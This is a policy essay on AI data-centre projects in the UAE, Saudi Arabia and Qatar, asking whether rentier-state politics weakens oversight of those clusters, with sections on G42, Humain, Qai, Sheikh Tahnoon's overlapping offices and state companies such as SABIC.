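# Frontier AI computing in the Gulf oil states, and what rentier politics implies for its oversight

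## What the Gulf states host, and what oversight of it means

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are monarchies on the Persian Gulf that grew rich by exporting oil and natural gas. Since 2025 they have also set out to host AI computing on a large scale. State-backed companies in all three are building or planning data centres that run on American chips, and American firms are to use much of the capacity. The largest project, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE, would be the biggest of its kind outside the United States.

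Political scientists have argued for about fifty years over what oil income does to a government. Much of that income is rent, which is income beyond what covers costs and a normal return on capital. Cheaply produced oil sells for far more than it costs to pump, and most of the difference is rent. A rentier state lives mainly on rents from abroad rather than on taxing its people. One long-standing view is that such states become less accountable, more secretive and harder for outsiders to bind by rules. If that view is right, it affects where the most capable AI systems should run and who can check them. Any answer also depends on what has been built in the Gulf, and a good part of what the three governments have announced does not exist yet.

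### Compute, training and model weights

Compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips, which are usually installed by the thousand in large data centres. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, said in the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* that "compute is the new oil". The comparison appeals to Gulf governments, but unlike oil, which comes out of their own ground, the chips come from American companies and need an American export licence.

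Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use compute in two ways. The first is training, which makes a model. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which at first produce nonsense. The chips feed the model text, measure the error in its guess at the next piece, shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day, takes a great many chips weeks or months. The chips must keep exchanging results, so developers place them close together and connect them with very fast links, forming a training cluster.

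Answering a request with a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes less computing than training. The operator loads a copy of the model's weights onto a modest number of chips and runs users' questions through it, and copies can run in many places at once. Inference and training now overlap, because the later rounds of training, which use trial and reward, consist largely of running the model. A site that its owners call an inference centre can therefore do part of the training.

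Even a site that only runs a model holds its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) point out in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, yet its weights fit into a few terabytes, which ordinary storage drives can hold.

The industry measures sites by the electricity they can draw. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes a Saudi plan for around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 320 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, 200 megawatts would serve about 64,000 chips and a gigawatt about 320,000. This is only a rule of thumb, because power use per chip varies a good deal between chip generations.

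### Why clusters go to the Gulf

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the financial returns of data centres in different countries and finds that the time it takes to get a site powered and working matters most. Cheap energy, the usual explanation for building in the Gulf, is therefore probably not the main one. The paper estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. Doubling its electricity price would cost it less. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the bill and cost about the same everywhere, so cheaper land or labour reduces the total only slightly, while a delay in getting power leaves expensive equipment earning nothing.

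The UAE and the United States top the ranking, largely because big projects move fastest there. But a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and losing a year and a half to war in the region would drop the UAE to fourth.

Money is the Gulf's other attraction. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that Gulf investors could finance AI sites more cheaply than the big American cloud companies and were more willing to build before demand was proven. By then, American projects had become too expensive for those companies to fund comfortably on their own, and American grids were running short of capacity.

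The Gulf's electricity supply is limited. At full size, the Emirati campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A state that can assign that much electricity, along with land and permits, without a long public dispute can offer developers something that many democracies cannot. Oil may therefore add to the Gulf's appeal less through cheap fuel than through the capital it has built up and, if the rentier argument holds, through a politics that lets the government move fast. An assessment that counts this speed as an economic advantage should also consider its political source.

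### The Emirati campus and Stargate UAE

Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed al Nahyan, unveiled the project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes plans for a 5-gigawatt UAE–US campus, with work starting on the first gigawatt and the Emirati company G42 leading a consortium with American partners.

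G42 is the dominant firm in Emirati AI. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it (Reuters, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, in The Straits Times, 2026). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, backs it. In 2025 Microsoft was its biggest customer and had a $1.5 billion investment in it and a seat on its board. G42 owns most of Khazna, which builds and runs data centres and had 29 in the UAE in 2025. Another G42 unit, Core42, rents out computing on chips in the Emirates and abroad, including in Texas. Mubadala also backs MGX, an AI investment fund that matters here mainly as a buyer of stakes in companies.

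The planned campus includes Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. According to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), the Emirati company G42 is building the cluster, and two American companies, OpenAI and the cloud provider Oracle, will operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also involved. The BBC reported that G42 is funding the project and that Khazna, another Emirati company, is putting up the infrastructure.

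Ownership of the chips is less clear. At a sister site in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres. Abu Dhabi may follow the same pattern, but in November 2025 the Commerce Department also authorised chip exports to G42, so some of the campus's chips may well be Emirati property. Public reporting does not make clear who owns the land. These details matter in a dispute because an owner can remove or resell chips, while a tenant's main recourse is to stop renting.

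Stargate UAE is probably still a building site, with a first section close to completion. Construction of the first gigawatt began in 2025, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) repeated that the first phase should be working before the end of the year. In late October G42 still expected to meet that target but had not named a date, and at the start of December there was no public confirmation of an opening.

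The other 4 gigawatts are further off and may no longer be built as a single campus. After Iranian strikes on the Gulf in 2026, four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project would likely become a network of data centres across the country. They expected the first phase to go ahead on the original site, with added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, and G42 replied that work was progressing as planned while details remained under review. If the sources are right, inspectors would eventually have several sites to visit instead of the one in the 2025 plan.

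The purpose of the capacity is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues expected the campus to serve both training and inference, but statements from the companies suggest an emphasis on inference. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has spoken of connecting every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, and Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has spoken of exporting AI services. Neither purpose requires training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi.

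### Saudi Arabia's Humain

The Saudi programme runs through Humain, a company launched in 2025 and owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the fund. Humain has no single flagship project comparable to Stargate UAE. It has several projects at different stages, and the largest are the least advanced.

Work has started on a data centre at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast that is part of the NEOM development. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes it as the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus, which Humain is building with the Saudi developer DataVolt. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026) describes the 100 megawatts as part of a 360-megawatt data centre. The two totals may refer to different phases of one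 plan. Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt wants to cut the building time sharply.

Nebius, which rents out AI computing, signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 of those 100 megawatts at Oxagon, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. The agreement covers data-centre capacity, which often means space and power for the customer's own chips, so Nebius rather than Humain could own half the hardware in the first phase.

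Elsewhere Humain is still choosing builders. In October it was seeking bids for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, a contract estimated at $1 billion with an option to double the size, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). A month earlier it had picked an infrastructure contractor for a 6-gigawatt campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes that deal as "early contractor involvement", meaning the builder joins while the design is still in progress. The 100 megawatts under way at Oxagon are less than 2 percent of 6 gigawatts.

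Humain also plans to serve American customers. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts Humain is developing with Nvidia are for an American customer the companies have not named. That programme was to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain for xAI, the developer of the Grok models. If built at that size, it would be the clearest case of a frontier developer depending on Saudi capacity, but the announcement is not evidence that the site is operating.

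Humain also said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. It would then be a large owner of hardware as well as a landlord, and could choose its own customers within the limits of the export licences. Oil money alone may not pay for this. Al-Eqtisadiah, in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), reported that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for its data centres. Outside investors would ask about costs and customers, questions that a project funded entirely by the state can more easily avoid.

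### Qatar's Qai

Qatar has the largest gap between permission and plant. Its national AI company, Qai, belongs to the Qatar Investment Authority, the state's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out an agreement to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into the country through 2028, a third of them for Qai and the rest for American companies' use. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's current term.)

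At the Saudi ratio of about 320 chips per megawatt, 300,000 chips would need over 900 megawatts. The publicly known projects in Qatar are much smaller. Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* reports that MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre operator, will supply 3.6 megawatts under a contract. MEED's *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre* (2026) reports that work on another site, of 20 megawatts, began in November. Qai is installing AI chips with MEEZA, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). Larger sites may follow now that the chips have been approved, but the agreement only limits exports and does not require anyone to reach that limit.

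Public accounts do not settle who will own the American-run share. Commerce refers to data centres "operated by" American companies, while the Dow Jones report in Morningstar, *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), describes them as "owned" by American companies. An American firm can operate a cluster in a building owned by a Qatari state company, but it would depend on that company for power, cooling and physical access. Commerce's wording is the better guide to the agreement, and it does not rule out that arrangement.

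Qai's most ambitious known project is in England. MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) reported that a joint venture between Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield is to provide capital for a data centre of more than 1 gigawatt at the Drax power station. The Qatari state would be an investor there, subject to British law and without the powers of a host government.

### Whether anyone has trained a frontier model there

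No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. This does not prove that none has, because smaller clusters operate in the region and developers need not disclose where they carried out each stage of training. But most of the sites above are unfinished, so the region has mostly lacked the large-scale capacity that a frontier training run would normally need.

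A state-owned model may have been trained abroad. In 2023 a G42 company released Jais, an Arabic and English model well below the frontier, after training it on a machine in California. Conversely, it could soon be common for American models to run in the Gulf.

### How far the three budgets depend on oil and gas

All three are petrostates, meaning that their budgets depend heavily on oil or gas, though to different degrees. Qatar budgeted for 197 billion riyals of revenue in 2025, with 154 billion, or 78 percent, coming from oil and gas. Saudi Arabia's finance ministry recorded 1,259 billion riyals of revenue in 2024, of which 757 billion, or 60 percent, came from oil.

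The UAE is harder to sum up in one figure. Each of its seven emirates owns the oil and gas under its own territory, Abu Dhabi has nearly all of it, and the federal budget is small. Oil and gas have brought in roughly half of combined federal and emirate revenue in recent years, and more when prices were high. Abu Dhabi, where G42 and the campus are, depends on them considerably more than Dubai does, so the national average understates oil's role in this project.

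Official shares can mislead in other ways. Saudi Arabia's "non-oil" revenue includes a value-added tax on spending by households whose salaries come partly from an oil-financed state. Sovereign funds hold past oil income that may not pass through the annual budget. Still, taxes are real and growing. The UAE has had a federal corporate tax since 2023, and Saudi Arabia's value-added tax is 15 percent.

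These figures also predate the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for the Gulf states. A bad year for exports could sharply reduce oil's share of revenue without changing how the state works, so a low figure for 2026 would not by itself be a sign that a country had stopped being a petrostate.

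### Four kinds of oversight

Oversight here means the ability to find out what somebody is doing with AI and to make them change or stop it. Oversight of a Gulf cluster involves at least four separate relationships, with different overseers and different things to examine.

Supplier-state oversight is the control the United States has over chips through its export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants export licences and enforces their conditions. Under the Qatari agreement, for example, those conditions cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on customers' identities, and BIS is to monitor compliance. Officials could learn from this monitoring where the chips are and who is renting them, but little about whether a model running on them is dangerous.

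In model oversight, regulators and independent evaluators examine what a developer's models can do and what precautions surround them. This depends more on who the developer is than on where the computers are. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, applies to a general-purpose model that a company offers in Europe, wherever it was trained. An evaluator in London can test a model that runs in Abu Dhabi if the developer gives access. Location starts to matter when the evaluator needs to check something physical, such as whether a cluster is doing what its operator reports.

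Domestic accountability is the power of the host's own public over its government, through elections, courts, a free press or a parliament that can refuse the government money. It determines whether anybody in the country can ask why electricity equal to a quarter of its current use should go to AI, or what the security services do with their share of the computing. Voters cannot remove the ruler in any of the three states. The relationship between public and government is the one that the rentier literature addresses directly.

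Corporate governance is the control that owners and boards have over the developer. OpenAI's directors, for example, could decide that the company should not keep its most valuable weights in a particular country. A Gulf state that hosts a developer's models may also be one of its owners, through shares held by the state's funds.

These relationships need to be considered separately because a government that answers to nobody at home could still comply fully with an American licence to secure the next shipment of chips. But they are not independent, especially in Abu Dhabi. The man who controls G42, which has to satisfy American licence conditions, is also the UAE's national security adviser. An American inspector with a complaint about the company could find that the Emirati official best placed to act on it is the man who controls the company.

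## The case that oil-state politics weakens oversight

The term "rentier state" once described European countries that lent money to foreign governments. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) gives Mahdavy's definition as a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments".

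Mahdavy placed the turning point between about 1950 and 1956, when several Middle Eastern governments won roughly half of the foreign oil companies' profits instead of the much smaller royalties they had received before. The new income depended on contracts with foreigners and very little on what the local population produced. Mahdavy argued that a government that can expand its services without heavy taxes becomes unusually independent of its people. A government that has never built a tax administration may also be bad at other work that needs extensive organisation. Both points matter for oversight, which depends on whether a government has to answer questions and is able to do so.

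### What makes a state a rentier state

In 1987, Beblawi and Luciani's *The Rentier State* extended the idea to the Arab world as a whole. Many later writers use the four-part definition from Beblawi's chapter in that book, *The Rentier State in the Arab World*. Rent must predominate in the economy, which is a matter of judgement because every economy has some. A substantial amount of it must come from abroad. Only a few people produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. The government must be its main recipient.

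Beblawi considers it crucial that the rent comes from abroad. If landlords collect high rents from local tenants, somebody in the country must produce enough to pay them, and those producers are likely to have some political influence. Rent from abroad can support a country with hardly any such producers. The small number of people who generate the rent matters for a similar reason. Although beaches, like oil fields, are natural resources, Beblawi would not count a country that lives on tourism as a rentier state if tourism employs most of the population.

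In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue and employed 2 to 3 percent of workers. Oil's share of revenue is lower in all three petrostates today.

Giacomo Luciani, the book's other editor, distinguished states by how they survive. A production state lives on taxes, so it needs its economy to grow and has to persuade or force people to pay. An allocation state receives its income from abroad, and its main task is to decide who gets it. Luciani classed a state as an allocation state if more than about 40 percent of its revenue came from oil or other foreign sources, and all three Gulf states are still above that threshold. The distinction may also explain why opposition is weak in allocation states, since a citizen who thinks their share is too small will usually do better by seeking a personal favour than by joining others to demand new rules.

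### How oil income could free a ruler from the public

Ross, a political scientist, sorted the theory's claims into three effects to test them statistically. Scholars still dispute the results, but Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This claim is more modest than the claim that oil creates them, and it fits the Gulf better because ruling families governed there before oil exports began.

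Ross's account of the rentier effect starts with taxation. It is modeled on early modern England and France, where kings had to ask taxpayers for money and taxpayers demanded a say in return. Taxpayers had a motive, since the money was theirs, and some leverage, since they could hide it or refuse to pay. When the state's income comes from oil, the public has neither the motive nor the leverage. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had previously influenced them.

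This argument assumes that taxes would otherwise have led to representation, which is doubtful. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence of this in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy. More recently, Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate in 2020, and it still has no elected parliament. But a few years is a short test, and oil still pays for most of the Saudi budget.

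The rentier effect also works through spending. Beblawi describes how Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait had the government buy land from notable families in the early 1950s at prices that had little to do with its market value. Qatar and the UAE later copied the method. Public jobs spread the money more widely, since almost every citizen who wanted one could expect to get one. Citizenship became a source of income because foreigners needed a local sponsor, who took a share of what they earned.

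This kind of money may make citizens patient with their government more than loyal to it. Ross cites Laurie Brand, who argued in a study of Jordan that declines in foreign aid and in remittances from workers abroad increased pressure for political representation in the 1980s. If that holds in the Gulf, a long interruption of oil exports could make governments there more accountable, or at least more worried about public pressure.

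The last part of the effect is that independent groups are weak. Traders in the Gulf states of the 1980s grew rich largely as exclusive local agents for foreign brands, a role the law reserved for nationals. Builders and suppliers depended on state contracts, which Beblawi says people regarded to some degree as royal favours. A business class that owes its position to the ruler is unlikely to finance a newspaper that criticises him. Researchers disagree about whether governments intended this. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions in the 1970s, while Ruth First found no consistent policy of holding back business in Libya. Intended or not, the result for oversight is that few people at home have both the resources and the independence to challenge the state.

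In many rich countries, growth brought higher education and specialised jobs, and people with scarce skills became harder to control. Growth from oil can raise incomes without changing work in this way. Ross calls this the modernisation effect, and it does not depend on anything the government does. The argument is weaker on education today, because young Gulf citizens are often well educated. But foreigners do much of the specialised work, and Beblawi wrote that they belonged to the labour force but not to the society. A data centre employs few people once it is built, so hosting AI is unlikely to change this by itself.

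All of these arguments face the objection that some other oil producers have been democracies. *Rents, Reform, and Authoritarianism* cites Norway and Venezuela as evidence that high rents are not enough to explain authoritarian rule. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and Venezuela held competitive elections for decades while it depended on oil revenue. Rent probably strengthens whoever controls the state when the money arrives, which in the Gulf was a small number of families.

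### Repression, and cameras that recognise faces

Ross's repression effect applies to people whom money does not satisfy. They may want a say in government as much as anybody else, but an oil-rich state can afford more police, soldiers and informers to stop them. Ross cites research on the Republic of Congo, where oil revenue in the 1990s paid for larger armed forces and a special presidential guard.

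AI could strengthen this effect by making surveillance less dependent on people. An officer can watch only a few screens, while software can search footage from thousands of cameras for one face. A large force of informers is also expensive, and some may sympathise with the people they watch.

The UAE's two largest cities already use surveillance systems, Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi and Oyoon (Arabic for "eyes") in Dubai. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes both. Each has access to thousands of cameras and uses software that recognises faces and interprets behaviour. The police use them for everything from traffic violations to national security. CSIS notes that Gulf states punish political dissent severely, and that this surveillance could restrict political speech further.

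The cameras are evidence that the state can monitor people, but CSIS does not cite a case in which either system led to the arrest of a critic. Cities in democracies have also bought facial recognition. A Londoner who objects to police cameras, however, can go to court, to the press or to a member of parliament, and British police have lost at least one such case. An Emirati has no comparable way to force a change of policy. If the rentier argument is right, oil helped to preserve a political system in which nobody outside the government can set limits on how the technology is used.

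### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices

Beblawi wrote that the oil states often blurred the line between public service and private interest, and that officials frequently used one to advance the other. Abu Dhabi's AI programme shows how far the two can overlap today. Sheikh Tahnoon became national security adviser in 2016, according to The National's *Profile* (2023), and Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi in 2023. He still held both posts in October 2026, when The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) reported on a meeting about possible collaboration.

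His public posts also cover AI policy and the state's money. In October 2026 the newspaper Aletihad reported that he had chaired a meeting of Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, on which the crown prince is his deputy. In June he chaired the emirate's Investment Affairs Council, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs Investment Affairs Council meeting* (2026). That council reviewed the first-quarter results of organisations including the national oil company, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's main sovereign wealth fund, according to the government website Invest with Abu Dhabi. He also chairs ADIA's board.

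Tahnoon bin Zayed has chaired board meetings of both G42 and the investment fund MGX, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

Sheikh Tahnoun's chairmanship of MGX is much better documented than any personal stake in it. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report that opposes the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE, describes MGX as owned and controlled by him, but Mubadala and G42 founded it. Emirati accounts do not present his business and security roles as separate. Al Amir wrote in *Sheikh Tahnoun*, a 2023 Gulf News article, that he manages a business portfolio that supports the country's national security interests.

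A tenant with a complaint about G42 would face the same difficulty as an American inspector. OpenAI's position is more awkward because Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs a fund that owns part of OpenAI. The company could take a security concern to Washington, but would struggle to raise it within the UAE without involving him.

The Senate Democrats, citing *New York Times* reporting, say that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. His earlier job is not evidence that G42 monitors its data-centre customers.

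This concentration of offices fits rentier theory, but oil may not be the main reason for it, since ruling families without oil also give relatives important posts. The theory is better at explaining why nobody in the country can object to the arrangement than at predicting whether Sheikh Tahnoon will use his offices to shield G42 from scrutiny or to make the company comply.

### Extending the theory to AI clusters

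The classic texts on rentier politics do not discuss AI. In *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) connect the two, but they ask a different question. They worry that any state that comes to rely on taxes from AI instead of taxes from workers will lose its reason to look after its citizens. They also wrongly include Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Generous spending on citizens is part of how the Gulf's rentier system works. In Beblawi's account, Gulf governments provided public services that were usually adequate and sometimes excellent, at little or no cost to the user.

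So the following five predictions about a hosted cluster are inferences from the theory. Its authors might not accept all of them.

### Prediction 1: the host will disclose little

Beblawi called the budget of an oil state "a one-sided document", a promise to spend with almost nothing asked of the public in return. A government that asks so little of the public owes it few explanations, and would have little reason to publish how much electricity and water a cluster uses, what the tenants pay, how much capacity the state keeps for itself or whether anybody has broken in. Most of what outsiders learn would come from the American companies, the US government or leaks.

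In many countries the public learns about misconduct from employees. Foreigners do much of the skilled work in the Gulf, and Beblawi describes them as lacking both security and political rights. A foreign engineer whose residence depends on a job has a strong reason not to report misconduct.

This prediction is most vulnerable when Gulf sites are compared with sites elsewhere. Data-centre companies are secretive in America too, and often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. The theory therefore holds up only if Gulf sites are noticeably more opaque than similar sites in Texas or Norway. It is also of little use for predicting private disclosure, since a government that discloses nothing to its own public may still share a great deal with a lender or an important tenant.

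### Prediction 2: the host will resist binding outside inspection

Governments that need to borrow often have to let outsiders examine them. A country that takes an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund, for example, agrees to regular reviews of its finances. Oil income reduces the need for such loans. Inspection also limits a ruler's discretion, which an allocation state depends on because a favour is worth less if a rule already guarantees it. A rentier government should therefore prefer promises that leaders can renegotiate in person to a treaty that gives inspectors a permanent right of entry.

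Oil money frees a government from the conditions attached to outside funding, but its sovereign wealth fund still needs American permission to buy a large shipment of Nvidia's best chips. Rentier theory also mainly concerns a state's relationship with its own people, which makes it a weak guide to how the state will treat a foreign supplier. A narrower and more plausible claim is that the host will accept the inspections it must accept to get chips, and resist those that bring it nothing, such as visits by independent evaluators or public reports of their findings.

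Emirati and Saudi plans for "digital embassies" count against even this version of the argument. As CSIS describes them, the plans would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the Gulf under their own national laws. A state determined to keep all its discretion would be unlikely to offer that. However, the host would concede legal authority more than physical control, because the data centers would still be within reach of its police and depend on its power grid.

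### Prediction 3: contracts will run through firms the ruler controls

If rulers stay secure partly by preventing independent wealth, they are unlikely to let an independent businessman control their country's largest new industry. So far they have not. Members of the ruling families or state funds control G42, Humain and Qai.

These facts support the theory less strongly because they were known before anyone derived the prediction. State companies also dominate important industries in countries with little oil, and only a government or a very large company could finance projects of this size. The evidence would be stronger if a private Gulf company tried to build a large cluster without royal backing and could not get land, power or chips.

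The theory suggests that the foreign tenants could end up like the old merchant families, with business too valuable to risk by complaining. Microsoft, for instance, is both an investor in G42 and a customer of it, and worked with G42 and OpenAI on TAMM, the platform Abu Dhabi residents use to renew licences and get other government services. A company with that many connections to one government has reasons to settle a security concern quietly. But the comparison is limited, because Kuwaiti merchants had few other places to trade, while Microsoft earns nearly all of its money elsewhere and answers to American law.

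### Prediction 4: the host will spend on protection and influence abroad

Beblawi observed that Gulf states gave money to other Arab governments much as they spent it at home, to buy allegiance or avoid trouble. Egypt, Syria and Iraq all received funds at different times, and the oil states hoped for peace and stability in return. The same reasoning suggests that a Gulf state hosting AI data centres will spend money on whoever could protect them or restrict its access to chips. Today that mostly means the American government and the companies that have influence with it.

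There are many possible examples. MGX has repeatedly bought shares in OpenAI, and the Senate Democrats' report attributes to Sheikh Tahnoon a large stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. The motive is hard to establish, and the effect is even harder. Investors with no political aims also wanted to own part of OpenAI, and a favourable decision that follows a payment may not have been caused by it.

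The United States also differs from the neighbours in Beblawi's examples, which were poorer than the Gulf states paying them and in some cases openly threatening. It is far more powerful than any Gulf state and can refuse them what they most want to buy. Gulf money may win over individual officials and companies more easily than it can change the policy of the whole government.

### Prediction 5: computing power will be available for domestic control

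According to the repression effect, a security service will use whatever the state can afford. CSIS warns that governments could use advanced chips allocated for civilian purposes to strengthen authoritarian rule. Language models make such chips more useful for surveillance than they were when the software mainly matched faces and number plates. The models can transcribe calls, translate messages and summarise what thousands of people have written, which previously required a large staff of trained readers. These tasks are all inference, which seems to be the intended use of much of the planned Gulf capacity.

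A security service that wanted to use chips rented by OpenAI would need OpenAI's cooperation or a way around its controls. It would face fewer obstacles with chips that belong to a state-backed company, though the conditions of the export licence would still apply. Senate Democrats report that a preliminary agreement in May 2025 set aside 20 percent of the UAE's chips, or 100,000 a year, for G42. The export authorisation that followed in November covered 35,000 Nvidia chips.

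It is much less clear that this surveillance depends on a large cluster. Falcon Eye and Oyoon both started before the Abu Dhabi campus was planned, and surveillance of a small population needs far less computing than training a frontier model. Emirati security agencies could probably do most of what they want with ordinary data centres and freely available models. Refusing them a gigawatt campus would therefore do little to protect Emirati dissidents. A campus might still have a marginal effect by making computing cheap enough that officials no longer have to choose whom to watch.

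## The case that Gulf states are capable and reliable hosts

Several Gulf monarchies own companies that are highly profitable and well managed, although rentier theory suggests that their governments have little reason to run companies well. If oil revenue funds the government and the public cannot remove the ruler, a loss-making factory can survive for decades as a source of jobs and favours. Many state companies in oil-rich countries fit that description. Steffen Hertog, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, set out to explain the Gulf exceptions in *Defying the resource curse* (2010). If he is right, a developer choosing where to put a cluster should care more about which of the host state's companies will run the site than about whether the host is a rentier state.

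### How some Gulf state companies escaped the usual problems

State companies tend to fail in similar ways. OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises in the Middle East and North Africa* (2013), which Hertog prepared with Alissa Amico, describes managers who answer to a ministry, a regulator, the treasury and sometimes a parliament, each with different demands. The company is supposed to make money while also creating jobs, selling cheaply and developing poor regions. Governments seldom let a large state company go bankrupt, so its managers can lose money for years with little consequence.

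Hertog's 2010 article gives two conditions for avoiding this. The first is that the country has no history of populist mobilisation. The governments of Egypt and Algeria built support among organised workers after independence, and later found it hard to cut jobs in state factories. The Gulf monarchs had made no such promises to workers. The second is that the rulers can set economic policy without other groups blocking them. They can then pick a few capable managers, shield them from the rest of the state and tell them to make a profit.

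Money and cheap energy help, but the OECD report points out that Libya, Algeria, Iraq and Iran had both and still failed to build viable heavy industry on a world scale.

### SABIC and the agency it replaced

Saudi Arabia tried to build heavy industry twice, which makes it a useful test. Its first attempt was Petromin, a state agency created in 1962, when the future King Faisal was prime minister. *Petromin* (Hertog 2008) traces the agency's history from archives and interviews. The agency had no capital of its own and worked from a budget that the government approved. Its mandate covered minerals, refineries, steel, glass, fertiliser and shipping. Its governor kept tight control, and many of the staff appeared underqualified. A fertiliser venture ended in arbitration, and many projects announced in the 1960s never got past the announcement. In 1975 the board nevertheless approved a $13 billion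 programme, although Petromin's foreign partners thought most of the large ventures would be only marginally economic.

King Faisal's assassination in March 1975 changed who had power. Crown Prince Fahd thought the oil minister and his protégés had become too strong, and he backed a new ministry that took petrochemicals and other heavy industry away from Petromin. In 1976 the ministry set up the Saudi Basic Industries Corporation (SABIC).

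SABIC was a company with authorised capital of about $3 billion and a small management team that spent several years studying projects before it expanded. The managers dropped or renegotiated every project they inherited. They controlled their own hiring and demanded better qualifications than other government employers did. Fahd also chaired a separate Royal Commission, which built two industrial cities for SABIC and private firms and could bypass the ministries responsible for water, power and roads. When the American company Dow abandoned a joint venture, SABIC built the plant without it.

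SABIC turned cheap Saudi gas into chemicals for export, and its output grew from 13 million tons in 1992 to 69 million in 2012. According to the OECD report, it had been consistently profitable since its large plants opened, even in the early 1990s, when foreign competitors were losing money. It has done less well recently and made a loss in 2023.

Petromin and SABIC had the same rulers and the same oil wealth, and neither had to satisfy unions or a parliament, so freedom from populist pressure can't explain why only one of them succeeded. Hertog attributes the difference to decisions that a few princes and officials made with "a variable mix of jealousy and administrative acumen". This is less reassuring for a foreign tenant than the 2010 finding suggests, because a good company can depend on one powerful patron who may die or lose influence.

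### Whether G42 and Humain meet the conditions

G42 and Humain easily meet the political conditions. No union or elected parliament can force either company to take on staff, and both have protectors at the top of the state. Sheikh Tahnoon backs G42, and the Saudi crown prince backs Humain and chairs it. This backing should get them land, permits and electricity quickly, much as Fahd's Royal Commission did for SABIC.

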